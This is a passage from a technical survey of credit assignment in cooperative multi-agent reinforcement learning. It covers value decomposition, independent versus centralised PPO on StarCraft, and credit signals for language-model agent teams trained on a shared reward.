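The changes were mostly ordinary engineering choices, including a different optimiser, learning targets based on several future steps, and larger networks. Reducing exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38 percentage points, but reducing it over a million steps made learning collapse.

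Hu and colleagues then searched the same range of settings for every method, using two maps to choose one general configuration for each. On nine difficult maps and a predator-prey task, QMIX averaged 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and weighted QMIX 90.5%. VDN was within four percentage points of QMIX on eight of the nine maps. On the ninth, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, VDN won 43% of battles and QMIX won 75%. The differences between the averages are too small to establish a ranking with only five runs per method, but the results show that much of the reported improvement over QMIX came from settings rather than richer mixing.

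The monotonic restriction may even help on these maps. Hu and colleagues tested it in two actor-critic methods, which don't need it to choose actions, and both learned more slowly without it. They attribute this to the StarCraft reward, which comes mostly from damage that can be divided among the units that caused it. This makes additive values plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because the damage a unit will do later also depends on what its teammates do now. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared leading methods with standard ones and found that success on StarCraft is a poor predictor of success on other tasks.

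### What the individual values mean

Rashid and colleagues call $Q_i$ a utility, a number agent i uses to rank its own actions. The training objective does not require $Q_i$ to be the agent's share of the team's return, and Sunehag and colleagues do not require it to be the expected return under any particular reward.

The size of these numbers is partly arbitrary. In VDN, you can add 100 to all of agent 1's values and subtract 100 from all of agent 2's without changing the sum or either agent's behaviour. In QMIX, you can multiply an agent's values by ten and divide its mixing weights by ten without changing the team value or the agent's behaviour. In QTRAN's solution to the three-by-three game, agent 1's value for A was about 5.9 higher than its value for B, while agent 2's was only about 1.9 higher. The game treats the two agents identically, so the difference between 5.9 and 1.9 doesn't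 show who contributed more.

An agent's value also reflects what it can see. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains that VDN assigns credit according to how well an agent's own observation and action predict the team's return. A unit that sees a nearly defeated enemy can therefore have a high value even if none of its actions would affect the outcome.

Differences in value between one agent's actions are more informative, but they depend on how its partners behaved in the training data. Suppose two rovers can watch a site, and the team earns 10 points if at least one of them does. If the partner watches half the time, independently of the first rover, VDN's best fit values watching 5 points above not watching. If the partner watches 90% of the time, the difference falls to 1 point, although the site and the first rover's abilities are the same. Finding out what the team would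 lose without that rover requires comparing outcomes with and without it, as a difference reward does.

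## Independent PPO on StarCraft: how much central training helps

COMA and QMIX both train with information that the agents lack when they act. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler method, independent PPO (IPPO), that does without this information. IPPO trains the units with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm designed for single agents, and gives each unit a critic that receives only that unit's observations. It beat QMIX on three difficult maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the standard set of StarCraft battles.

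### How PPO limits each update

PPO is an actor-critic method that collects a batch of episodes, makes several training passes over it and then discards it. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of a recorded action under agent i's new policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big],$$

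where $A_i$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action had a probability of 60%. If its advantage is positive, the agent gains nothing from raising the probability above 72%. If its advantage is negative, the agent gains nothing from lowering it below 48%. These are not hard limits, because updates for other situations change the same network and can push the probability further.

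In a team, clipping also slows the changes that each agent sees in its partners. In the matching game, the risky branch gives a reward of 10 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. If the partner chooses action a 60% of the time, a is worth +2 on average. As long as the partner stays between 48% and 72%, the value of a is between −0.4 and +4.4. Without any limit, the partner could switch to b entirely, and a would be worth −10.

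IPPO did poorly without clipping on all six maps where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for removing it, so clipping must do more than slow learning down. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found a similar pattern in a closely related algorithm. On StarCraft, making 15 passes over each batch led to worse policies than making 5 or 10, and setting ε to 0.2 or higher often made policies worse too. Both groups suspect that large policy changes disturb the other learners, but neither tested that explanation directly.

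### What MAPPO adds

IPPO was only partly independent. Its critic used local input, but all units shared one policy network and one critic network, so each learned from everyone's experience. After ten million steps, IPPO's median win rate was 90% on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 80% on Corridor and 60% on 6h_vs_8z. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave the critic the full state of the battle instead of local input, the results on several hard maps became much worse.

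Work by Yu and colleagues suggests a reason. Their method, multi-agent PPO or MAPPO, differs from IPPO only in what the critic receives. They compared four kinds of central input:

- All units' observations joined together. This input grows with the team, and it worked badly on maps with many units.
- The game's global state, which gives every unit's health, weapon status and distance from the centre of the map. It is the same for all units, so it does not tell the critic which unit it is judging or what that unit can do next. It did poorly on the harder maps.
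- The global state plus the unit's own observation.
- The global state plus the unit's own observation, with duplicate features removed.

A critic that receives only the global state therefore lacks information that a local critic has. Both inputs that combined global and local information worked well. The table gives median win percentages over six runs on some of the harder maps, where MAPPO used the combined input without duplicates.

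| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| MMM2 | 91 | 87 | 88 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| Corridor | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88 | 84 | 9 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 70 | 39 |

IPPO's win rate was within four percentage points of MAPPO's on all 23 maps except 27m_vs_30m, which has the largest team. The format of the central input could matter as much as having one. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO won 63% of battles when its input included the duplicates, 20 points less than IPPO, although results there varied widely between runs.

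We can infer little about central training from PPO's lead over QMIX. After Hu and colleagues later tuned QMIX, it won more than 90% of battles on the two maps where it did worst here. In a simulated football exercise with three attackers, PPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. Every player there observes the whole field, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method, and access to hidden information did not cause the gap.

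Independent PPO can still fall into the trap in the climbing game, as it did in a hunting task that punished agents for attacking alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the StarCraft maps probably don't contain this trap, perhaps because units can turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

### What a central critic changes

More information might seem certain to make a critic more useful. Lyu and colleagues showed in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this is not so. Let $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ be a central critic's value for all agents' histories and actions. Agent i's local critic sees only $h_i$ and $a_i$. If both critics are exactly right about the current policies, the local value is the central value averaged over everything the agent cannot see:

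$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

Write $g_i$ for $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the change that makes the agent's action more likely. It depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,g_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i]\;g_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,g_i\big].$$

The two critics give the same update on average, but not the same amount of noise. For each component of the gradient,

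$$\operatorname{Var}[Q\,g_i] = \operatorname{Var}[Q_i\,g_i] + \mathbb{E}\big[g_i^2\,\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid h_i,a_i)\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so updates from the central critic are at least as noisy as those from the local critic. But the local critic has to average out the same variation while it learns its values, and relearn them when the partners change. A central critic can therefore be easier to train, even though an accurate local one gives steadier updates.

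This result applies to critics whose action values take the place of the return. MAPPO mostly uses its critic as a baseline, which it subtracts from the rewards the team actually received. Central information reduces noise when the critic is used this way. Suppose a hidden coin flip changes the team's return by +10 or −10, and the agent's choice changes it by +1 or −1. The agent picks each action half the time. The table shows the signal it receives after choosing the better one.

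| Signal | Coin adds 10 | Coin subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Return minus a local baseline | +11 | −9 |
| Return minus a central baseline | +1 | +1 |
| Local action value | +1 | +1 |
| Central action value | +11 | −9 |

Every row averages +1. Seeing the coin helps if the algorithm subtracts the coin's effect and hurts if it leaves the effect in.

Lyu and colleagues also showed that a critic given only the state can bias the gradient, as in Dec-Tiger, where it assigns no benefit to listening. A state-only critic averages over all the histories that could have led to a state, although the agents' next actions depend on which history occurred. The bias disappears if the state alone determines the expected return, for example when all agents see the full state and act on nothing else. A state value also causes no bias if it is used only as a baseline subtracted from the complete return, because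 its errors then only add noise. MAPPO's advantage estimates rely partly on the critic's predictions of later returns, so errors in those predictions can bias the gradient. Its critic avoids most of the problem because it also receives the agent's own observations and can have its own memory.

### Battles that agents could win almost blind

Hidden information can help a critic only if the outcome depends on it. To test this for StarCraft, Ellis and colleagues trained policies that received little more than the current time step, and these won a substantial share of battles on many maps (*SMACv2*, 2022). The original maps start every battle with the same units in the same places, against an opponent that follows a fixed script, so a team can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. If a battle unfolds nearly the same way every time, a local critic can also predict the outcome well from the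 time step and a partial view.

SMACv2 randomises the units' types and starting positions and gives each type its own sight and attack range. An optional challenge hides some enemies from some units, so one unit may have information that its teammates need.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined how much other benchmarks test partial observability. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents on 37 scenarios, with ten runs each, and compared agents with memory to agents that reacted only to their current observation. Memory improved returns significantly in 16 scenarios. In the other 21, the reactive agents did about as well.

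The actions of trained agents depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, so agents often tracked the past without getting more reward. But the lack of a gain from memory doesn't prove that a task is easy. Memory brought no significant gain in the card game Hanabi, where players must draw conclusions from each other's hints, and Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the training methods' failure to use memory.

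Memory helped on all 12 combat maps in a fast simulator modelled on StarCraft, so the maps came out better than SMACv2's findings might suggest. Nine were based on the original maps and three were randomised. Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's history helps to predict another agent's actions beyond what that other agent knows itself. It did on six of the nine original maps and two of the three randomised ones. The redesign therefore did not make this kind of hidden information noticeably more common, though three randomised maps are too few to settle the question.

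On all 12 of these maps, the median gain from memory was larger than that from a central critic. On 2s3z, for example, memory raised the return by 1.24 and the central critic by 0.01. In these battles, the information available to an agent when it acted mattered more than the information available to its critic.

### Newer comparisons

The benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues compared eleven methods on tasks without an opposing team, with five runs per task. All eleven use some form of central training, so the results show which uses of central information work better with larger teams, but not whether central training is necessary. In one task, agents must spread out over as many landmarks as there are agents. With four agents, the value-decomposition method QPLEX had the best score of all, −767, against MAPPO's −971. With eight, QPLEX fell to −13,260 and MAPPO to −5,926. In a task where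 six agents hold doors open for each other by standing on pressure plates, MAPPO scored −494, MAA2C −547, QMIX −3,462 and QPLEX −5,184. MAPPO and MAA2C use central information only to estimate how well the team is doing, while QMIX and QPLEX also have to learn how the agents' separate values combine.

This ranking did not hold in a version of the video game Pong in which two agents observe images and keep a ball in play together. QMIX scored 200 and MAPPO scored 13.

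The comparison by Tessera and colleagues is more direct because IPPO and MAPPO differ mainly in the critic's input and their agents did not share networks. The median difference favoured MAPPO in 29 of the 32 scenarios where agents had only partial information, though many of the differences were small. The typical gain in return was about 0.10 on the nine combat maps based on the original SMAC and about 0.33 on the three randomised maps. This fits the idea that a central critic helps more when agents cannot memorise the battle, although again only three maps were randomised.

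Return alone can hide differences in how well agents work together. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses a task in which agents choose jobs spread over a grid. If two agents choose the same job, the nearer one keeps it and the other loses a turn. The researchers trained up to nine methods on each of nine versions of the task and compared them in pairs. In 121 of the 276 pairs, returns differed by at most 1%, but in 38 of those 121, one method lost at least twice as many turns as the other.

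No training regime was best on every measure. MAPPO and MAA2C often had high returns but did not always have the fewest clashes. In a food-gathering task with two agents that saw the whole grid, independent Q-learning had a slightly higher return than MAPPO (0.99 against 0.98). It also failed in 19% of its attempts to pick up food, compared with 53% for MAPPO. With three agents, independent Q-learning's return dropped to 0.30, while MAPPO's stayed at 0.98.

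Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, tested learners that store every value in a table. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, under six combinations of speed and stamina rules. Central Q-learning kept one table of joint actions per team, while independent Q-learning kept one table per agent. Central learning did worse for both predators and prey, and the difference was significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the 5×5 grid and in all 24 on the 8×8 grid.

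Changing how the central learners chose their actions clearly helped in only one setting. Each agent normally averaged the joint table over everything its partner might do, so like Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, it made little use of the joint values it had. When both predators instead carried out the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey with unlimited stamina in 24 steps instead of 41 on the small grid. This helped little or not at all in the other settings on that grid. It made the predators slower on the large grid, where in 80–94% of cases the team had never tried the joint action with the highest value in its table.

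This study is weak evidence against central training in general. A predator could catch prey alone, so the task never required teamwork. The central learners also trained on the team's summed reward, while each independent learner trained on its own. On the small grid, with equal speeds, unlimited stamina and both teams using the same method, switching independent learners to the summed reward lengthened the chase by 3.3 steps, and the joint table added another 4.3. Such comparisons can also be fragile. On the large grid, changing how independent learners broke ties between equally rated actions reversed the ranking of the two methods in four of six settings.

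### Arguments for and against central training

Yu and colleagues give the usual argument that a central critic can predict returns more accurately, which makes policy updates less noisy. The coin example supports this only where hidden information explains much of the variation in returns. A better critic can at most help agents find the best policy for the information they have, because they still have to act without the hidden information.

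A second argument is that central information makes learning steadier while the partners are changing. In a one-step game, a critic that sees the joint action has a fixed target. In the climbing game, for example, (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11 whatever the agents' policies are. In longer tasks, the central critic's targets also move, because the value of an action depends on what the agents will do later. Clipping reduces this movement without any central information, which may be why independent PPO did much better than earlier independent methods.

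The difference in computing time between MAPPO and IPPO is negligible. Cardei and colleagues report 0.64 hours against 0.61 for their smallest task and 14.3 against 14.1 for the one with the most jobs. The stronger objection to central training is that it requires access to all agents' observations or the true state, which may be impossible to get for agents that learn after deployment.

Scale is a bigger problem for methods that estimate the value of joint actions than for a critic that only estimates how well the team is doing, because in large teams most combinations of actions go untried. On StarCraft, MAPPO's clearest gain over IPPO came with the largest team.

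Schroeder de Witt and colleagues questioned whether central state information was useful on SMAC, since their independent learners did so well without it. But agents can partly solve SMAC from memory, which makes it a poor test of whether hidden information helps, so their results can't show that such information is useless elsewhere. The 29 scenarios that favoured MAPPO suggest a modest but widespread benefit.

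### Which tasks gain

These scores from Yu and colleagues and Cardei and colleagues show how much the benefit of a central critic depends on the task. In Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the maximum score is 25.

| Task | What the central critic adds | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food gathering, three agents, full view | Little or nothing | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Food gathering, three agents, limited view | Information outside the agent's view | 0.87 | 0.79 |
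| Hanabi, two players | The player's own cards | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Hanabi, five players | The player's own cards | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| Smallest warehouse, four robots | Information outside the robot's view | 4.7 | 18.5 |

The clearest requirement for central training to help is that agents lack information that affects the return. In the job-choosing task, every agent sees everything, and MAPPO and IPPO had identical average returns in seven of the nine versions. The food-gathering results are less clear. MAPPO led when three agents had a limited view, but it also led by 0.98 to 0.91 when two agents had a full view, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

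The gain also tends to grow with the number of partners. In Hanabi, MAPPO scored 0.1 points lower than IPPO with two players, but 0.5, 1.0 and 2.3 points higher with three, four and five. This is possibly because every other player can see and act on the cards hidden from a given player, so in a larger group the outcome is harder to predict without knowing those cards. The gain may also be larger when agents depend closely on each other physically. Tessera and colleagues included five tasks in which several agents each control some joints of a single simulated robot, and the median difference favoured MAPPO in all five.

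Frequent rewards probably matter too, because a critic with a larger input needs more data to learn which parts of it are relevant. The warehouse robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery, and IPPO did better than MAPPO with four of them. That result is uncertain because Cardei and colleagues did not tune either method for the warehouse, their five runs varied widely, and MAPPO had scored 17.1 on a harder version of the smallest warehouse in the benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

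A central critic helps little when the difficulty is getting agents to choose the same good option at the same time. In the repeated climbing game, MAA2C's agents settled for a payoff of 7 per round even though their central critic had all the necessary information.

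## Language-model teams rewarded for a single answer

Teams of language models also often learn from a single shared reward, but a single action can be a whole page of reasoning. A training algorithm therefore can't list an agent's alternatives and average over them as COMA does, and generating even one alternative takes time. In many systems, the reward also covers only part of what the agents wrote. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) study a simple case in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Several agents each answer a maths problem, a router picks one answer, and the system grades only that one.

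### Paying only the chosen agent

The designer can give the grade to every agent. Training on this shared reward changes each agent in the right direction on average, but the reward is noisy because an agent receives the grade even when the router picked another agent's answer. Another common rule, winner-take-all, gives the grade to the agent whose answer the router picked and nothing to the others.

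Ben-Gal and Tong compare the two rules in an example with two agents. After both agents answer, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Agent 1's contribution is its difference reward with absence as the default, since without agent 1 the router would have to pick agent 2's answer. The last column shows how much less agent 2 earns because agent 1 is present.

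| Who is correct | Shared reward (average) | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's winner-take-all reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives 0.8. When only agent 2 is correct, including agent 1 lowers the team's reward by 0.8, but agent 1 loses nothing.

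This distorts training when an agent can influence the router. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. Agent 1 is equally accurate whether it writes cautiously or confidently, but the router picks it 50% of the time when it sounds cautious and 80% when it sounds confident.

| Agent 1's style | Agent 1's expected pay | Agent 2's expected pay | Team's expected reward |
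|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Confident | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Winner-take-all trains agent 1 to sound confident, although this lowers the team's accuracy by nine percentage points. Shared reward trains it to sound cautious.

The general proof is short. Let $U_i$ be agent i's expected pay under winner-take-all. Exactly one agent receives each grade, so the team's expected reward J is the sum of all the $U_j$. The winner-take-all update follows the gradient of $U_i$ alone, and its bias is therefore

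$$\nabla_{\psi_i} U_i - \nabla_{\psi_i} J = -\nabla_{\psi_i} \sum_{j \ne i} U_j .$$

The term missing under winner-take-all is the effect of agent i's behaviour on the other agents' rewards. This term is zero if the router's choice doesn't depend on the content of the answers, because then no agent can change another's chance of selection. But a router is useful mainly because it can select good answers over bad ones, so winner-take-all is biased in general.

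### Contribution signals and noise

A contribution signal is the reward minus a baseline that ignores the agent's own output. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that every such signal has the same expected gradient as shared reward. Let H be the prompt and any earlier outputs, $A_i$ agent i's output and $B_i$ the baseline. The proof requires

$$\mathbb{E}[B_i \mid H, A_i] = \mathbb{E}[B_i \mid H],$$

which means that knowing what agent i wrote does not help to predict the baseline. The baseline's contribution to the gradient then averages to zero, as in the proof for COMA. In the two-agent example, the team's reward without agent 1 depends only on agent 2's answer. The agents write without seeing each other's work, so this baseline meets the condition.

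An inaccurate baseline therefore need not bias the update. But contribution signals can't point the agents towards a better solution than the shared reward does, so they can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong divide a signal's noise into a part that no baseline removes, a part due to the distance between the signal's baseline and the best baseline, and a part from estimating the signal.

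Estimation is difficult here because the system grades only one answer. To estimate the value $g_j$ of agent j's answer, the algorithm starts with a prediction $\hat\mu_j$ and corrects it if the router picks that answer:

$$\hat g_j = \hat\mu_j + \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{router picks } j]}{p_j}\,(G - \hat\mu_j).$$

Here G is the grade, and $p_j$ is the probability that the router picks agent j's answer. Dividing by $p_j$ makes the estimate correct on average. But when the router picks an answer that it chooses only 2% of the time, the correction is 50 times the prediction error. The problem is worst when the router strongly favours one agent, because estimating what the team would earn without that agent depends on the value of answers the router rarely picks.

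Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise in teams of three agents. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with its own add-on weights and role instructions. The agents worked on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that they solved 51–61% of the time before training. The table gives the mean squared size of an agent's update, relative to shared reward.

| Signal | Update 25 | Update 150 |
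|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 |
| Winner-take-all (biased) | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Exact contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated contribution | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The exact contribution requires grading every answer, so it served only as a comparison. The estimated contribution became much noisier as the router grew more confident. The hybrid signal leaves the division out of the baseline. It predicts whether an answer is correct from the share of other answers to the same problem that end in the same number. The hybrid signal was slightly noisier than shared reward when it used the router's own learned predictions instead.

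### Three agents and nine agents

The hybrid signal's lower noise did not improve training in teams of three. Over seven runs of 500 updates, agents gained 4.6 percentage points of accuracy with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid signal and 3.4 with the estimated contribution. These differences are too small to show which method is better. All four predictions about training that Ben-Gal and Tong committed to beforehand failed. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal in these teams, so there was little noise to remove.

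The estimated contribution has more room to improve on shared reward in larger teams. Before training, with a suitable prediction model, it had 41% of the noise of shared reward in a team of three, 15% in a team of six and 9% in a team of nine. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore ran a second experiment with nine agents. Three stayed untrained, and the other six filled two roles, with three identical copies in each. All three copies in a role saw the same problems, chosen answers and grades, but one learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the estimated contribution. Comparing copies from the same team cancels out the luck they share.

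The router picked one of the nine answers uniformly at random, so an agent's contribution is one-ninth of the difference between its grade and the average grade of the other eight. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how many copies collapsed, meaning that their accuracy ended more than five points below the untrained agent's.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution | Collapsed, in the same order |
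|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3 and 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6 and 5 of 6 |

The pre-registered test covered the three lowest learning rates, where the contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). The contribution signal also tolerated twice the learning rate that shared reward did. With each signal at its own best rate, the contribution signal led by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

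The uniform router limits what we can learn from this experiment about real systems. It removes the bias from winner-take-all, and the contribution signal's 21 wins in 30 against that rule were not statistically significant. It also keeps every selection probability at 1/9, which avoids the tiny probabilities that made the estimate noisy in the smaller teams. Because the router picks at random, the team's expected score is the average of its members' scores, so the agents have nothing to coordinate.

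The evidence for the bias itself is mostly theoretical. Ben-Gal and Tong could not detect it statistically in their language-model measurements, but winner-take-all did worse than shared reward in all eight small simulated systems where they could compute exact gradients. All the training runs used the same model and the same set of maths problems.

### GRPO with several agents

Many language-model teams train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between several attempts at the same task. As Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, describe it, the system makes N attempts and gives attempt i the advantage

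$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the average reward of the N attempts and σ is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. GRPO applies this number to everything the model wrote in the attempt, and limits the update by clipping as PPO does. In a team, the plain version gives the same number to all the agents that took part. Ben-Gal and Tong's noise results do not carry over to this method. When they divided by the standard deviation as GRPO does, their hybrid signal became 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward.

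Feng and colleagues found another problem when a team calls some agents more often than others. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and a search agent acts once in each of two attempts, one of which fails. Compared with the whole group, its output in the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.38 and its output in the failed one −2.65. Compared with the agent's own average, the two would be +1 and −1. The first pair gives updates whose squared size is on average about 3.6 times as large, because of the

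$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

factor, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the steps where agent k acted.

Dr. MAS, Feng and colleagues' method, normalises each agent's rewards with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, which sets this factor to 1. They tested it on a search team in which one agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, another searches and a third writes the answer. When each agent was a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the team trained with plain GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. That team's average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 43.8% for the team trained with Dr. MAS and 42.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. In the other three search settings, Dr. MAS gained only 1 to 2.4 points over plain GRPO. The method keeps updates at a reasonable size, but it does not identify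 which agent was responsible for a particular success.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, also give each kind of agent its own baseline. Their method, M-GRPO, trains a main agent and a sub-agent as separate models on separate servers. The main agent may call the sub-agent twice in one attempt and ten times in another, so the algorithm randomly duplicates or drops sub-agent records until every attempt has eight. The sub-agent's reward combines correct formatting, the correctness of the main agent's final answer, and another model's rating of the sub-agent's work. On three sets of web-research tasks, M-GRPO did better than both a single trained agent and a main agent trained with frozen sub-agents.

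### Estimating one agent's effect on the answer

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduced CCPO for a pair of agents. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver uses it to produce the answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, CCPO also has the Solver answer without help and subtracts the score for that answer from the team's score. The solo score is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The Solver's contribution can't be measured the same way, because without the Solver there would be no answer to grade.

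With GRPO, CCPO beat shared reward in 13 of 18 combinations of model and test set. On the test closest to the training data, it gained between 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points. Results on the other tests varied a lot. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. CCPO also needs extra answers and grades, and the experiments did not give shared reward the same amount of computation.

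SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers. Its credit signal is an approximation of the Shapley value, but in practice it is a difference reward, computed by masking one worker at a time and checking whether the final answer is still correct. The planner's credit is proportional to the average positive credit of its workers. Because an answer is either right or wrong, when the team succeeds, that average is the share of workers it needed to succeed. When the team fails, the planner gets zero credit, even if it started a very harmful worker.

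Two workers that find the same fact both receive zero credit, like the redundant rovers, and neither adds to the planner's credit. SHARP also rewards every agent for a correct final answer and for valid tool calls. On four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.56%, compared with 30.81% for the best method that gave all agents the same outcome reward and 27.89% for a single agent trained with GRPO.

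Masking a worker while leaving everything else in place can also be misleading. The planner may have changed its later instructions after reading the worker's report, and those instructions stay in the record when the report is masked. The comparison result then still depends on what the worker wrote, so Ben-Gal and Tong's condition for an unbiased baseline may not hold.

*COSAC* directly accounts for how later agents react to earlier ones in teams whose members act in a fixed order. In one of its experiments, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser write a Python program together, and the team reward is the share of tests the final program passes. The value of a good plan depends largely on what the other three do with it. COSAC fits a model that predicts the team reward from each agent's output. It then has the later agents continue from the actual plan and from alternative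 plans, and compares the predicted rewards. The continuations require computation but no additional tests of the finished program.

In simulations where agents chose between four simple actions, COSAC's advantage depended on team size. With two agents, shared credit missed slightly less reward during training than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125 on a normalised scale). The two methods were about equal with four agents, and COSAC missed less with ten (0.102 against 0.125). In the programming experiment, COSAC reduced the reward missed during training by 61%, but a single task accounted for 81% of its gain in average reward. Without that task the reduction was 24%, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods reached the same final reward.

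### Credit for messages, roles and new agents

A Dec-POMDP has a fixed number of agents, but a language model can start another agent in the middle of a task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) extends this model with actions that create and remove agents. A team then also has to learn when to start an agent, which agent to give a task, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. If the team has an orchestrator, the orchestrator makes these decisions.

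It is hard to assign credit for the decision to start a sub-agent because the result also depends on how well the sub-agent does its job. A bad report might mean that the orchestrator should not have asked for help, or that it asked for the right thing and the sub-agent did it badly. *Shared Prefixes, Better Credit* (2026) proposes TreeCredit, which trains a router to choose the next agent or operation. TreeCredit tries several choices after the same partial transcript, so differences in earlier work can't affect the comparison. It ranks the choices first by whether they lead to a correct answer, then by cost.

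A message can receive credit in a similar way. The algorithm replaces one message, replays the rest of the work and compares the rewards. This is accurate, but the replays use up reward evaluations. In COSAC's simulations, where every method had the same number of evaluations, the replay method C3 missed more than twice as much reward as shared credit did, because it had fewer evaluations left for ordinary updates. In Zhang's collection of 84 works, only C3 explicitly estimates this kind of credit for messages. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), counted only six multi-agent papers among 69 on credit assignment for language models.

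One model often plays several roles. SHARP's planner and workers share all their weights and differ only in their instructions, so training the workers also changes the planner. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses the same arrangement for research tasks. The main agent learns from the team's result, while a separate model judges how useful each sub-agent's report was, without seeing the main agent's final answer. Reports judged helpful can't receive a negative advantage when the team fails, and reports judged harmful can't receive a positive one when it succeeds. This adjustment depends on what the sub-agent wrote, so unlike a baseline, it can change the direction of training, for better or worse depending on the judge.

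### Kimi K2.5's orchestrator

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which avoided the problem of dividing credit between it and its sub-agents. The final result alone was still not a sufficient reward. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the orchestrator can settle into doing all the work itself, a failure it calls serial collapse. This resembles the safe branch in the matching game, because an orchestrator that rarely delegates gets little experience of delegating well.

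The training reward therefore has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}} .$$

The first part of the reward is for starting sub-agents. Alone, it would encourage the orchestrator to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The third part measures the quality of the final result. Training gradually reduces the weights on the first two parts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero, so that by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

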